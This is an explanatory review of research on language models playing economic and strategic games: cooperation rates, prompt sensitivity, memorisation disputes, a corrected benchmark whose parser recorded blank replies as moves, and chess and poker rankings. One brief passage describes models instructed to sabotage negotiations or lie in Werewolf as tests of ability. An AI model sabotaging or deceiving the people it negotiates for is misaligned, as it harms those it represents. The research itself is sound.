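Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until retaliation was no longer possible and then always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most final rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of them. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may not apply backward induction to these choices.

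GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly differ in how often they cooperate, but the size of the gap, 48-fold in the headline figure, depends on which partners they played. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as fixed strategies. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition. Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocates, so its partners greatly affect its cooperation rate. By the rates in the table, it would cooperate in about 71% of rounds with a partner that cooperates three-quarters of the time, but in only about 27% with one that cooperates a quarter of the time. GPT-5 Nano would stay near 2% with either.

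The same doubt applies to the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models and its larger ones, since only the Haiku models played against other models. Comparisons among the sixteen models are more reliable, and they suggest that a company's next model can behave very differently from its last. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3, while OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

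Some of Affonso's labels also overstate the differences between models. Affonso calls Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder" because it cooperated after only 2.8% of defections, but calls GPT-4.1, which did so after only 1.5%, a "strict reciprocator".

### Generosity under different wordings

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another who has no say. The game involves no strategy, so whatever the first player gives away looks like generosity. People give about 28% on average. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction and ran each one ten times on eight models. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the conversation starts.

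Most models usually split the money evenly. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly deviated from this under any condition. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied much more, even between slightly different wordings that were supposed to be neutral, and it was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". DeepSeek's long system prompt made several other companies' models more generous too.

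An experiment with a single wording could therefore have reported almost any degree of generosity for Gemini. DeepSeek and Claude split the money evenly more consistently, but this doesn't show that they are generous, because nobody receives the money and half each is the obvious answer to any question about sharing.

Prompt changes that carry no information can also affect results. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open-weight models. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such changes of form had significant effects in only 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changes of content, such as giving the model a selfish persona, had effects in 56 of 111. The low rate for changes of form is somewhat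 reassuring, but a researcher can't know in advance which models will be sensitive to which details.

### Fixed habits or responses to the game

Level-k theory explains play by the number of steps a player reasons ahead. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, and so on. In a standard test, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level 0 averages 50, level 1 picks about 33 and level 2 about 22. Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a language model recognises the type of game, retrieves one level for it and stays at that level without updating its beliefs during play.

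Teo tested one model family, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the number game, each model's answers clustered at one or two values, while people's answers were more spread out. In a ten-round public goods game, four players each received 20 tokens per round, and every token a player put into the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Even when told in the prompt that it was the last round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount.

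The evidence that the models' play is fixed is stronger than the evidence that it reflects particular levels of reasoning. The largest model picked 44.44 in the number game at every randomness setting, which falls between level 0 and level 1. That number equals 100 × (2/3)², so the model may have taken two steps from a starting point of 100. In the public goods game, each token contributed returns less than half a token to the player, so a player who wants only tokens should contribute nothing at any level above 0. A positive contribution therefore doesn't correspond to any of those levels.

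A flat line of contributions is also ambiguous when all the players are copies of one model, because players who match one another would produce it too. When Teo told the largest model what others gave on average, its own contribution rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average, as people's contributions do. Steady contributions in an announced last round are harder to explain as matching. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, defected in the last round, which Teo thinks may be an ability that appears only in larger models.

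*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ambiguity by varying both the stakes and the partners. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left; otherwise, they lose everything with probability p. If everyone contributes an equal share of the 120, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The two are equal at p = 1/2, so on average a group does best by contributing nothing when p is lower and exactly 120 when it is higher.

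Over 3,950 games with five models, most contributions barely depended on the risk. Four models paid about an equal share at every positive risk level, and four of the five paid even when the risk was zero. Paying at zero risk can't be caution or concern for the group, because it helps nobody. The original prompt never told the players what they were playing for. Huynh and colleagues then tried a neutral wording, which changed little at zero risk, and added a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered, which changed a lot:

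| Average units paid, out of 40 | Original prompt, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.1 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

For three of the models, much of the apparent cooperation at zero risk disappeared once they had a goal. The researchers tried only one phrasing of the goal and no group goal, so the change may come from having any explicit goal or from having a selfish one. Even with the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. A very cautious player might reasonably pay at low risk too, but caution can't explain why Grok's groups kept paying long after they had reached the target.

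When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually say which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but they then contributed the same amount as before. GPT-4 had similarly predicted its partner's alternation without acting on it.

The results with scripted partners are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. For four of the models, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with the type of partner. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 4.5 units when its partners always contributed the maximum. Claude Haiku and Gemini almost entirely stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. The models did adapt to their partners, but rarely in the most profitable way. They played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best play was the equal share they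 tended to contribute anyway.

Qwen and Grok kept paying 8 to 16 units per game after the outcome was decided. Some of these payments may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

Mixed groups revealed a weakness that did not appear in self-play. Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, with each player contributing exactly 2 units per round. When one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and left the pool 2 units short. These results come from low-cost production models playing one type of game, so they may not carry over to the strongest systems.

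### The dispute over memorised experiments

Most of these games are famous, and the models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. That possibility led to a dispute over the naming game, in which members of a group meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. A match earns a reward and a mismatch brings a penalty. Human groups eventually settle on one name, even though no member sees the whole group.

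In May 2025, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* that groups of language models do the same. They also found that a group could favour one name even when its members had no preference when tested alone, and that a small committed minority could overturn an established name.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. After a successful match, the simulation cuts each player's list to the matched name, which makes later matches more likely whatever the model does. More seriously, the models may be reproducing published results from their training text, a problem known as data leakage. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted that the players would converge.

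Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the prompt describes a two-player game and that every model they asked interpreted it that way. A model that followed its own advice would stick to the first name that worked, which would hinder agreement across the group because different pairs start with different names. They add that groups of Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned an agreed name for another even without a committed minority, which would be unexpected if the models were following a memorised script that ends in stable agreement.

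The reply makes a good case that the group's behaviour isn't a memorised script, but it doesn't show that each player's rule is independent of the literature. A model could have learned from papers to pick whatever has worked recently, and many players following that rule could settle on a shared name and then give it up under pressure from a persistent minority. Barrie and Törnberg's test shows that models can recognise the game, but it doesn't show that recognising it affects how they play. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, whether a model could identify a game didn't predict any of its behaviour.

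To tell whether a model is remembering how people usually play or responding to the game in front of it, researchers need cases where the two lead to different choices. Bin Tareaf built one from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other can reject it, normally leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers below about 30. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, so a player who follows the payoffs should reject everything below 40. Offers between 30 and 40 are therefore the useful test, because a model relying on memory would tend to accept them.

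Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained to reason, correctly rejected offers below the guaranteed 40 points and accepted those above. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which looks very much like the human threshold from its training data. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points in place of the guaranteed 40, so it wasn't responding to the incentive at all. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperation was always the better choice, Qwen3-32B also defected in 32% of last rounds, and never earlier.

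Bin Tareaf found a third explanation for the naming game results that neither side had stressed. In five models, copies agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. All players saw the list in the same order, and the parser also recorded unreadable replies as the first name. When each player got its own shuffled list and the default became a random name, these models needed 75 to 129 interactions to settle instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test could register agreement. This was still much faster than in a standard simulation. Copies of one model seem biased towards the same names, which produces quick agreement without memorised experiments or much negotiation. Repeating the game with groups that mix different models would help test this.

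Altered payoffs can show that a model isn't simply repeating a famous result, but not where its general tendencies came from. Finding that out would require training otherwise identical models with and without the relevant literature, which outsiders can't do with commercial models. New predictions offer another partial test. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models match people's average behaviour, and registers predictions for game settings outside the original human experiments. If people then behave as predicted, the models can't have copied those particular results, though they may still have drawn on what they had read about human cooperation. None of these studies tried altered payoffs on frontier models, so Gemini 3 Pro could have worked out its last-round defection from the payoffs or reproduced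 it from its training data.

### Negotiation among six parties

Bargaining in ordinary language is less like the textbook games, and its outcomes are harder to score. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024), six models negotiate over a construction project with five issues to settle. Each model represents one party, such as the developer or an environmental group, and has a secret table of points for every option and a minimum total below which it should refuse a deal. After several rounds of discussion, the leading party proposes a final package. It succeeds if at least five parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimums.

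The benchmark measures agreement by the share of episodes that end in an acceptable deal, with a stricter count for deals that satisfy all six parties. It measures individual gain by the points each party gets from a deal under its secret scoring table. It also records how often a model proposes a deal worth less to it than its own minimum, which is a mistake.

Reaching agreement doesn't make any one party the winner. When copies of one model play all six parties, a deal is a success for the group, and it may have depended on one party giving up nearly everything it wanted. Individual gain doesn't identify a winner either, because a party that gets 55 points from a deal hasn't lost to one that gets 80. Pursuing a higher score can also prevent a deal. Suppose a party needs at least 50 points and can choose between a package worth 55 that everyone accepts and one worth 90 that two others must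 refuse. If it pushes for the 90, there will be no deal.

A model that concedes easily will raise the agreement rate but lower its own gain, and which measure matters more depends on whom the model is negotiating for. In some versions, the researchers instruct one party to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. Success in such a role, like successful lying in Werewolf, shows an ability rather than a tendency.

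## The corrected four-game benchmark: software errors reported as model behaviour

A model's recorded choices are evidence of its tendencies only if the model made them. In March 2026, Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun released a benchmark of how well language models reason about other players' minds, using 1,855 games among seven models. When they later checked their results against the raw transcripts, they found that their software had supplied many of the recorded moves. Their correction, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, withdraws most of the original findings.

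The first version reported that models in a bluffing game converged on equilibrium play, meaning strategies that neither player could improve on by changing alone. When they held a low number, the models bluffed 52% of the time in the first two rounds and 35% in the last two, close to a calculated equilibrium rate of 34.0%. The first version also reported a correlation of −0.95 between models' ratings at bluffing and at predicting a partner's confidence, which it presented as a trade-off between strategic reasoning and empathy. It described Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the only model that played the prisoner's dilemma strategically.

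### Four games and an auction

Each game was supposed to test a different social skill:

- In Strategic Claim, the bluffing game, each player draws a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides how high a claim to challenge. A game lasts ten rounds.
- The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs, and the players can exchange messages before each choice.
- In Say the Same Thing, two players start from different words and try to name the same new word within 20 rounds.
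- In Text-Dixit, one player gives a clue to one of six surreal scenes and predicts how confident the other will be in their guess.

An auction served as a control, meant to reward calculation without requiring much reasoning about the other player's thinking. Each of two bidders privately learns what an item is worth to them, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Most of the models were small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

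### Blank replies recorded as moves

The harness limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a model writes in. A reasoning model writes its reasoning before it answers, and those tokens count towards the limit. If it reaches the limit while still reasoning, the harness receives a blank reply. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes the same fault in a different kind of system and warns that any limit below 2,000 tokens is unsafe for a reasoning model with a substantial prompt. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 11 models and found that eight gave invalid output with a limit of 1,500 tokens, while all 11 gave valid output on the same prompt when the limit was 8,000.

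A limit of this kind therefore mostly silences models that reason at length, which is awkward for a study of reasoning. The parser made things much worse by entering a fixed move for each blank reply without marking it:

| Game | Recorded for a blank reply | How the result looked |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | A claim that almost never counted as a bluff | An extremely honest player |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defection | A ruthless player |
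| Say the Same Thing | A filler such as the word "word" | A player choosing odd words |
| Auction | The equilibrium bid | A perfect bidder |

In Strategic Claim, the software supplied 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, it recorded 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 choices as defections because the replies were blank. The first version had reported that Kimi K2's cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over a game, and interpreted this as well-timed defection. More likely, the prompt grew with the game's history, so the model reasoned for longer and ran out of tokens more often. *The Copy Ceiling* describes this link between longer prompts and longer reasoning, but the correction doesn't test it here.

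The auction default is the most misleading of the four. If the other bidder offers half of a value drawn evenly from 0 to 100, a bid of b wins with probability 2b/100. A player who values the item at v then expects to gain (v − b) × 2b/100, which is largest when b = v/2. The software entered this equilibrium bid whenever a model returned nothing, so failing to answer made a model appear to bid better. The first version had used the auction's near-zero correlations with the other games as evidence that those games measured something beyond general strategic competence. The defaults in the auction data make that evidence weak.

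### Rating points from moves nobody chose

The blank replies also affected models that answered properly, much as other players' errors did in MindGames. Unlike this benchmark, MindGames logged the errors as errors.

A player that always defects can't lose a prisoner's dilemma. Over fifteen rounds, it beats constant cooperation by 75 points to 0 and tit-for-tat by 19 to 14. Only an opponent that also defects in every round can draw. Kimi K2 did answer some of the time, so its games were less extreme, but cooperative opponents still lost rating points because the software recorded its missing answers as defections. Kimi K2 was rated 1886, while GPT-4o-mini, which cooperated in 99.5% of rounds, was rated 1320, the lowest of the seven.

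In Strategic Claim, the defaults had the opposite effect, because a player that never overstates its number usually makes the lower claim and loses the points for the comparison. The software had supplied nearly all of Kimi K2's moves and about 86% of GPT-5-mini's, and these two models had the lowest ratings, 1187 and 1258. Every model starts at 1500, and the winner of a game takes rating points from the loser. These two ended up a combined 555 points below their starting level, while the other five were a combined 588 above it. The other five models' apparent skill at bluffing therefore came partly from playing against default moves.

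This also undermines the correlation of −0.95. The two models that ranked lowest in bluffing ranked highest in Text-Dixit, so the defaults seem an obvious explanation. Removing both models from the published ratings still leaves a correlation of about −0.95 among the other five, but that isn't evidence of a real trade-off between the two skills, because those five earned their ratings partly against the two that were removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies were also often cut off, and the software had to recover its bluffing moves from fragments. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that the valid data can't establish whether the correlation exists.

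### Why the equilibrium bluff rate is 2/3

Separately, the target of 0.340 was wrong because the first version had calculated it for a game with different payoffs from the one the models played.

In the actual game, the higher claim earns 3 points and a tie earns 1. A player who challenges a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, and one who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points to the player who made it. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, challenging it gains 4p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is zero at p = 1/3. Opponents should always challenge if bluffs are more common than that, and never if they are rarer. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, exactly a third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are bluffs.

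To produce that proportion, players who draw a 1 claim 5 or 6, and players who draw a 2 claim 3 or 4, choosing between the two numbers with equal probability. Players who draw a 3 or more tell the truth. A player draws a 6 with probability 1/6, and draws a 1 and then claims 6 with probability 1/12, so one in three claims of 6 is false. The same calculation works for claims of 3, 4 and 5.

Bluffers must also have no reason to prefer a different false claim. All four claims are equally common, so raising a claim by one step turns a tie into a win a quarter of the time and a loss into a tie another quarter of the time. That adds 2/4 + 1/4 = 3/4 of a point on average. In equilibrium, opponents never challenge a 3, and they challenge a 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 3/16, 6/16 and 9/16. Each step up therefore adds 3/16 to the risk of losing 4 points, which lowers the expected score by the same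 3/4 of a point.

The benchmark measures bluffing only when a player holds a 1, 2 or 3. In this equilibrium, players always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3, so the bluffing rate by that measure is 2/3. The rate over all six numbers is 1/3, which is close to the old target, but the first version didn't compare that rate with the target. Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that this equilibrium is unique, so there may be others.

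The old calculation was also internally inconsistent. Its payoffs required two in five claims to be bluffs, but its proposed strategy made about half of the claims of 6 false. The first version described the solution as approximate and left an exact one for later. In the game as played, an opponent could gain about 1.05 points per round by exploiting the proposed strategy.

A fall in bluffing from 52% to 35% would be a move away from equilibrium when measured against the correct target. The fall itself isn't reliable either, because the pooled figures included moves that the software had supplied.

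### Were the models reasoning strategically?

To measure how rational the models were, the first version used quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a theory in which players make mistakes but make costly ones less often. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′))

where U(a) is the action's expected payoff, given how the others play, and the sum runs over all available actions. In equilibrium, every player follows this rule and the expected payoffs match the resulting behaviour. At λ = 0, choices are random, and as λ grows, the player more reliably picks the best action.

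Kimi K2's fitted λ in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.10, while every other model's was close to zero. A parser that repeatedly enters "defect" by default produces a high λ, because defection always has the higher payoff within a single round and the model therefore appears to almost always choose the better option.

The fitted values of λ would be hard to interpret even with clean data. Doubling all the payoffs halves λ, so the first version's comparison of a model's λ with human values from other games is not meaningful. The formula for U in the bluffing game also used the wrong payoffs. The correction no longer treats λ as a measure of rationality.

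It then tests whether any strategic theory predicts the bluffing better than a simple habit. For each model, Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated one overall bluff rate from 70% of the games and used it to predict choices in the other 30%. They compared this with QRE and with equilibrium play. The table sets the recorded bluff rates beside the theory that had fitted each model best in the first version:

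| Model | Bluff rate with a 1, 2 or 3 | Best fit in first version | Source of the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.732 | Random play | Model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.711 | QRE | Recovered from cut-off replies |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.630 | QRE | Model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.291 | QRE | Model |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.109 | Equilibrium | Model |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.127 | Random play | 86% software |
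| Kimi K2 | 0.003 | Equilibrium | 99.5% software |

The simple bluff rate did at least as well as every strategic theory for all five models with usable data. For GPT-4o-mini, it assigned a typical probability of 0.70 to the model's actual choices, while QRE assigned 0.50, no better than a coin toss. A constant rate of 2/3 did equally well for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, but only because their own rates were close to 2/3.

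The models also bluffed with the wrong numbers. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, although the equilibrium strategy is to always bluff with a 1 and never with a 3. A model can therefore bluff at roughly the right overall rate without following the equilibrium strategy.

Among valid replies in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout, whereas the first version had reported a decline to 70%. The first version had also described this cooperation as a departure from backward induction. Backward induction doesn't apply here because the prompt gave only the number of the current round, so the players didn't know that every game lasted 15 rounds.

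In Say the Same Thing, the first version reported identical ratings for all models and concluded that frontier models solve the game trivially. The scoring gave both players the same score in every game, so the ratings would have been identical however the models played. The conclusion was still mostly right. In the 264 games with only valid moves, 99.6% of pairs reached a common word, and 63% did so in the first round. Across all games, including those with defaults, the second most common word that players "agreed" on was "word".

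### Changing the wording of the bluffing game

The first version also tested how much bluffing depended on framing. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku each played ten self-play games under each of three prompts. The original prompt used the words "claim" and "challenge", a formal one used "report" and "verification threshold", and a minimal one gave the payoffs without a story. Both models' bluff rates apparently dropped to exactly zero under the two new prompts, and the first version concluded that the game's story had caused the strategic behaviour.

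A bug in the analysis code produced the zeros. After the correction, Claude Haiku's rate was near 0.59 under all three wordings, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.08 under the original wording to 0.65–0.67 under the other two. For GPT-4o-mini, at least, the effect was therefore the reverse of the one first reported.

The cause of the rise is unclear because the new prompts changed more than the tone. The formal prompt replaced the game's vocabulary and also explained how the game works, which may have made the advantage of bluffing clearer. The minimal prompt removed the story and made the payoffs more prominent. The original wording might have discouraged GPT-4o-mini from making a false "claim", or the new prompts might have made the rules clearer.

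In either case, the differences between models in the main experiment depend on the prompt. Claude Haiku bluffs far more than GPT-4o-mini under the original prompt, but slightly less under the other two. GPT-4o-mini's new rate also happens to match the equilibrium rate of 2/3, so someone who had run only the minimal prompt could easily have reported that it plays the equilibrium.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

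The first version resampled the games to estimate uncertainty, refitted λ under three sets of prior assumptions, and recalculated the main correlation with each model left out in turn. The results passed these statistical checks because such methods test whether a pattern is stable, and a parser that always enters the same move produces a very stable pattern. Kimi K2's λ of 1.10 had a narrow 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.20.

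Reading even a few of Kimi K2's transcripts would have revealed the blank replies, and reading the reworded bluffing games would have revealed bluffs where the analysis reported none. If every move had been marked valid or invalid, the researchers could have counted the defaults before interpreting the results. These checks would not have corrected the 0.340 target, which required an exact solution of the game as the software implemented it. Another simple test would be to run the whole pipeline with a player that returns only blank replies. The pipeline is faulty if it labels that player honest, ruthless or optimal.

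Pechon-Elkins and Chun have released the transcripts and validity marks, so others can check the correction's central claim. The solver and the corrected analysis code are due in a later release.

Parser defaults are also common in other studies. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a study of models checking one another's solutions, found that blank reviews had counted as approval on 29% of problems in an early run. The researchers shortened the reviewer's input and discarded the earlier results. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the software defaults to "green" after ten failed attempts, although this never happened with the model used in the main experiments.

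Some studies exclude invalid moves instead. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), on coordination games, asks the model once more, then flags the round and excludes it from the statistics. Affonso excluded unreadable replies, which made up less than 1% of replies for every model and game. Exclusion is safer than inventing a move, but it can bias the results if a model fails mostly in long or difficult rounds. For Kimi K2 in Strategic Claim, excluding invalid moves would have left six to analyse.

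A default does less harm when its effect is known and works against the finding. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) records unreadable replies as defections, so the cooperation it reports can't come from the parser. The logs for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contain no defaults in 40,000 decisions. For the other five models, the researchers kept just the final decisions, so they can say only that defaults made up at most 2%.

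## Kaggle Game Arena: frontier models at chess and poker

The language models of 2024 were poor at strategy games. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on ten well-known games, including tic-tac-toe, Nim and liar's dice, with 50 matches per pairing and each player going first in half of them. The models lost nearly every match to an ordinary search program in the four games without luck or hidden information, but were roughly even with it in most of the others. In *GameBench*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) used nine obscure games for which they knew of no strategy guides. The human baseline, mostly one member of the research team, rated above every model. GPT-4 rated below an agent that moved at random, largely because it lost every match of one game. When prompted to reason step by step, it rated above the random agent.

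Game Arena repeated the exercise with much stronger models and far more games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' September 2026 report covers eleven models from February of that year, so its rankings are already somewhat out of date.

### Chess ratings from 40 games per pair

Every pair of models played 40 games of chess, with colours balanced, no list of legal moves and a loss after four failed attempts at a move. A second tournament used the same rules but started each game from a set opening. In both, the ratings count upwards from DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest model:

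| Model | Rating, normal start (95% interval) | Rating, set openings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 (1217–1428) | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 (1205–1405) | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 (928–1107) | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (849–1018) | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 (701–868) | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 (556–725) | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (425–603) | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (163–323) | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (124–277) | 228 |
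| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 (50–211) | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1,203 points above Claude Haiku 4.5, which gives it an expected score of 0.999 under the Elo formula. Forty games are too few to show this directly, since winning all 40 would show only that a model is probably at least 440 points stronger. The rest of the gap is inferred from both models' results against opponents rated between them, which assumes that playing strength is transitive.

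The order of the top two models is also uncertain. A 28-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 0.54, and Gemini 3 Flash was slightly ahead with set openings.

These numbers aren't human chess ratings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues connected their scale to established engine ratings by having the models play several levels of the chess engine Stockfish, but they caution that this works less well for models outside the engine's range.

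### Where models lose their games

To find out when the stronger models pull ahead, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning at every position. They then averaged these estimates across games, matching positions by the fraction of the game played. The models stay roughly level through the opening. In the middle of the game, the Gemini models' chances start to climb, while those of the Claude models and DeepSeek steadily fall. These gradual trends could reflect an accumulation of slightly worse moves, but they could also reflect a single decisive blunder in each game, because averaging over blunders made at different points would also produce a gradual trend.

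Illegal moves show a similar pattern. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. A common mistake was ignoring a check. How often a model needed retries also depended on its opponent's strength, so a fixed formatting problem isn't the only cause of illegal moves.

The rating doesn't show whether a weak model lost track of the board or picked legal but bad moves. Giving models a list of legal moves could change the lower half of the table considerably, since illegal moves caused most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in an earlier Game Arena competition. Leaving the list out is reasonable if the benchmark should also measure board tracking, but then a low rating is weaker evidence of poor planning.

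### Memorised openings and newly invented games

When free to choose, the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, in which Black responds to White's king's pawn advance by moving the c-pawn two squares. This is one of the most heavily analysed openings in chess, so the models could have played their first moves from memory. Also, 40 games that follow similar lines provide less statistical information than 40 varied ones.

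Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added the second tournament for this reason. Each game began from one of 20 popular openings, taken from the chess site Lichess, in which each side had already made one move. The only change in the ranking was that the top two models swapped places, and no rating moved by more than 75 points.

This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the Sicilian. It is weaker evidence about memory in general, because popular openings are also the best documented, and after one fixed move each the models can still follow lines they have read. But most games soon leave known lines, and the engine analysis shows that the models differ mainly after that point. Memory probably hides the weak models' faults early on more than it explains why the strong ones win.

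A stricter test would use games that nobody has written about. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write the rules and code for each. In one, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25, and claiming a number that isn't prime also gives points to the opponent. The researchers used self-play to train small programs on each game. They kept 126 games after discarding those that crashed, those that went on too long, and those in which no trained program could reliably beat another.

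Each language model then played 30 matches of every game against one of these programs and was given a list of the valid moves. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%. The three reasoning models won between 31.1% (o3-mini) and 36.3% (o1). All the games were winnable, since other trained programs won an average of 91% of the time against the same opponents.

The reasoning models' advantage suggests that working through a position helps when there is little to remember, although these models are now well behind the frontier. The low scores don't show that memory improves the same models' chess. To show that, the researchers would need to test them on familiar games against equally difficult opponents. Costarelli and colleagues suggest a different test, giving a model a strategy guide and seeing whether the guide helps more in obscure games than in famous ones. If it does,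 the model had probably already learned the advice for the famous games.

Generated games also have biases. The filtering raised the share of number games from 20% to 37% and cut combat games from 31% to 9%, apparently because number games are easier to program correctly. The model that wrote the games, o1, scored highest, though it may have been the strongest model in the test.

### Big blinds and mirrored deals

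Game Arena's poker is two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared cards, which appear in stages with a round of betting at each stage. Before each hand, one player must put in a small blind of 1 chip and the other a big blind of 2 chips. Both players start every hand with 200 chips, whatever happened in the last one. The score is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands:

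BB/100 = 100 × (net chips won / 2) / hands played

GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands over 180,000 hands, a profit of about 84,000 big blinds. A player who folded every hand would alternately lose half a big blind and a whole one, which averages 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 per 100 hands, more than it would have lost by always folding.

Luck is a serious problem in poker because one hand can win or lose 100 big blinds, so Game Arena replays each series of deals with the players' cards swapped. Suppose model A's skill is worth s big blinds over a series and the cards it first receives are worth L. It wins s + L the first time and s − L the second, so the average is s. In practice, the luck cancels only partly because the models bet differently with the same cards and have a different history to learn from each time the series is played.

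Each pair played 10,000 deals in both directions, or 20,000 hands. Ten models (all except Claude Haiku 4.5) make 45 pairs, which gives 900,000 hands in total. Even so, the 95% intervals extend 4 to 12 big blinds either side of the score:

| Model | BB/100 (95% interval) | Hands on which it chose to bet | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 (40 to 54) | 96% | 933 |
| o3 | +29.7 (22 to 38) | 89% | 1009 |
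| Grok 4 | +27.1 (15 to 39) | 92% | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 (12 to 24) | 83% | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 (6 to 20) | 87% | 189 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 (0 to 12) | 69% | 1297 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 (−18 to −2) | 79% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 (−19 to −11) | 55% | 1325 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 (−27 to −10) | 81% | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 (−103 to −87) | 90% | 525 |

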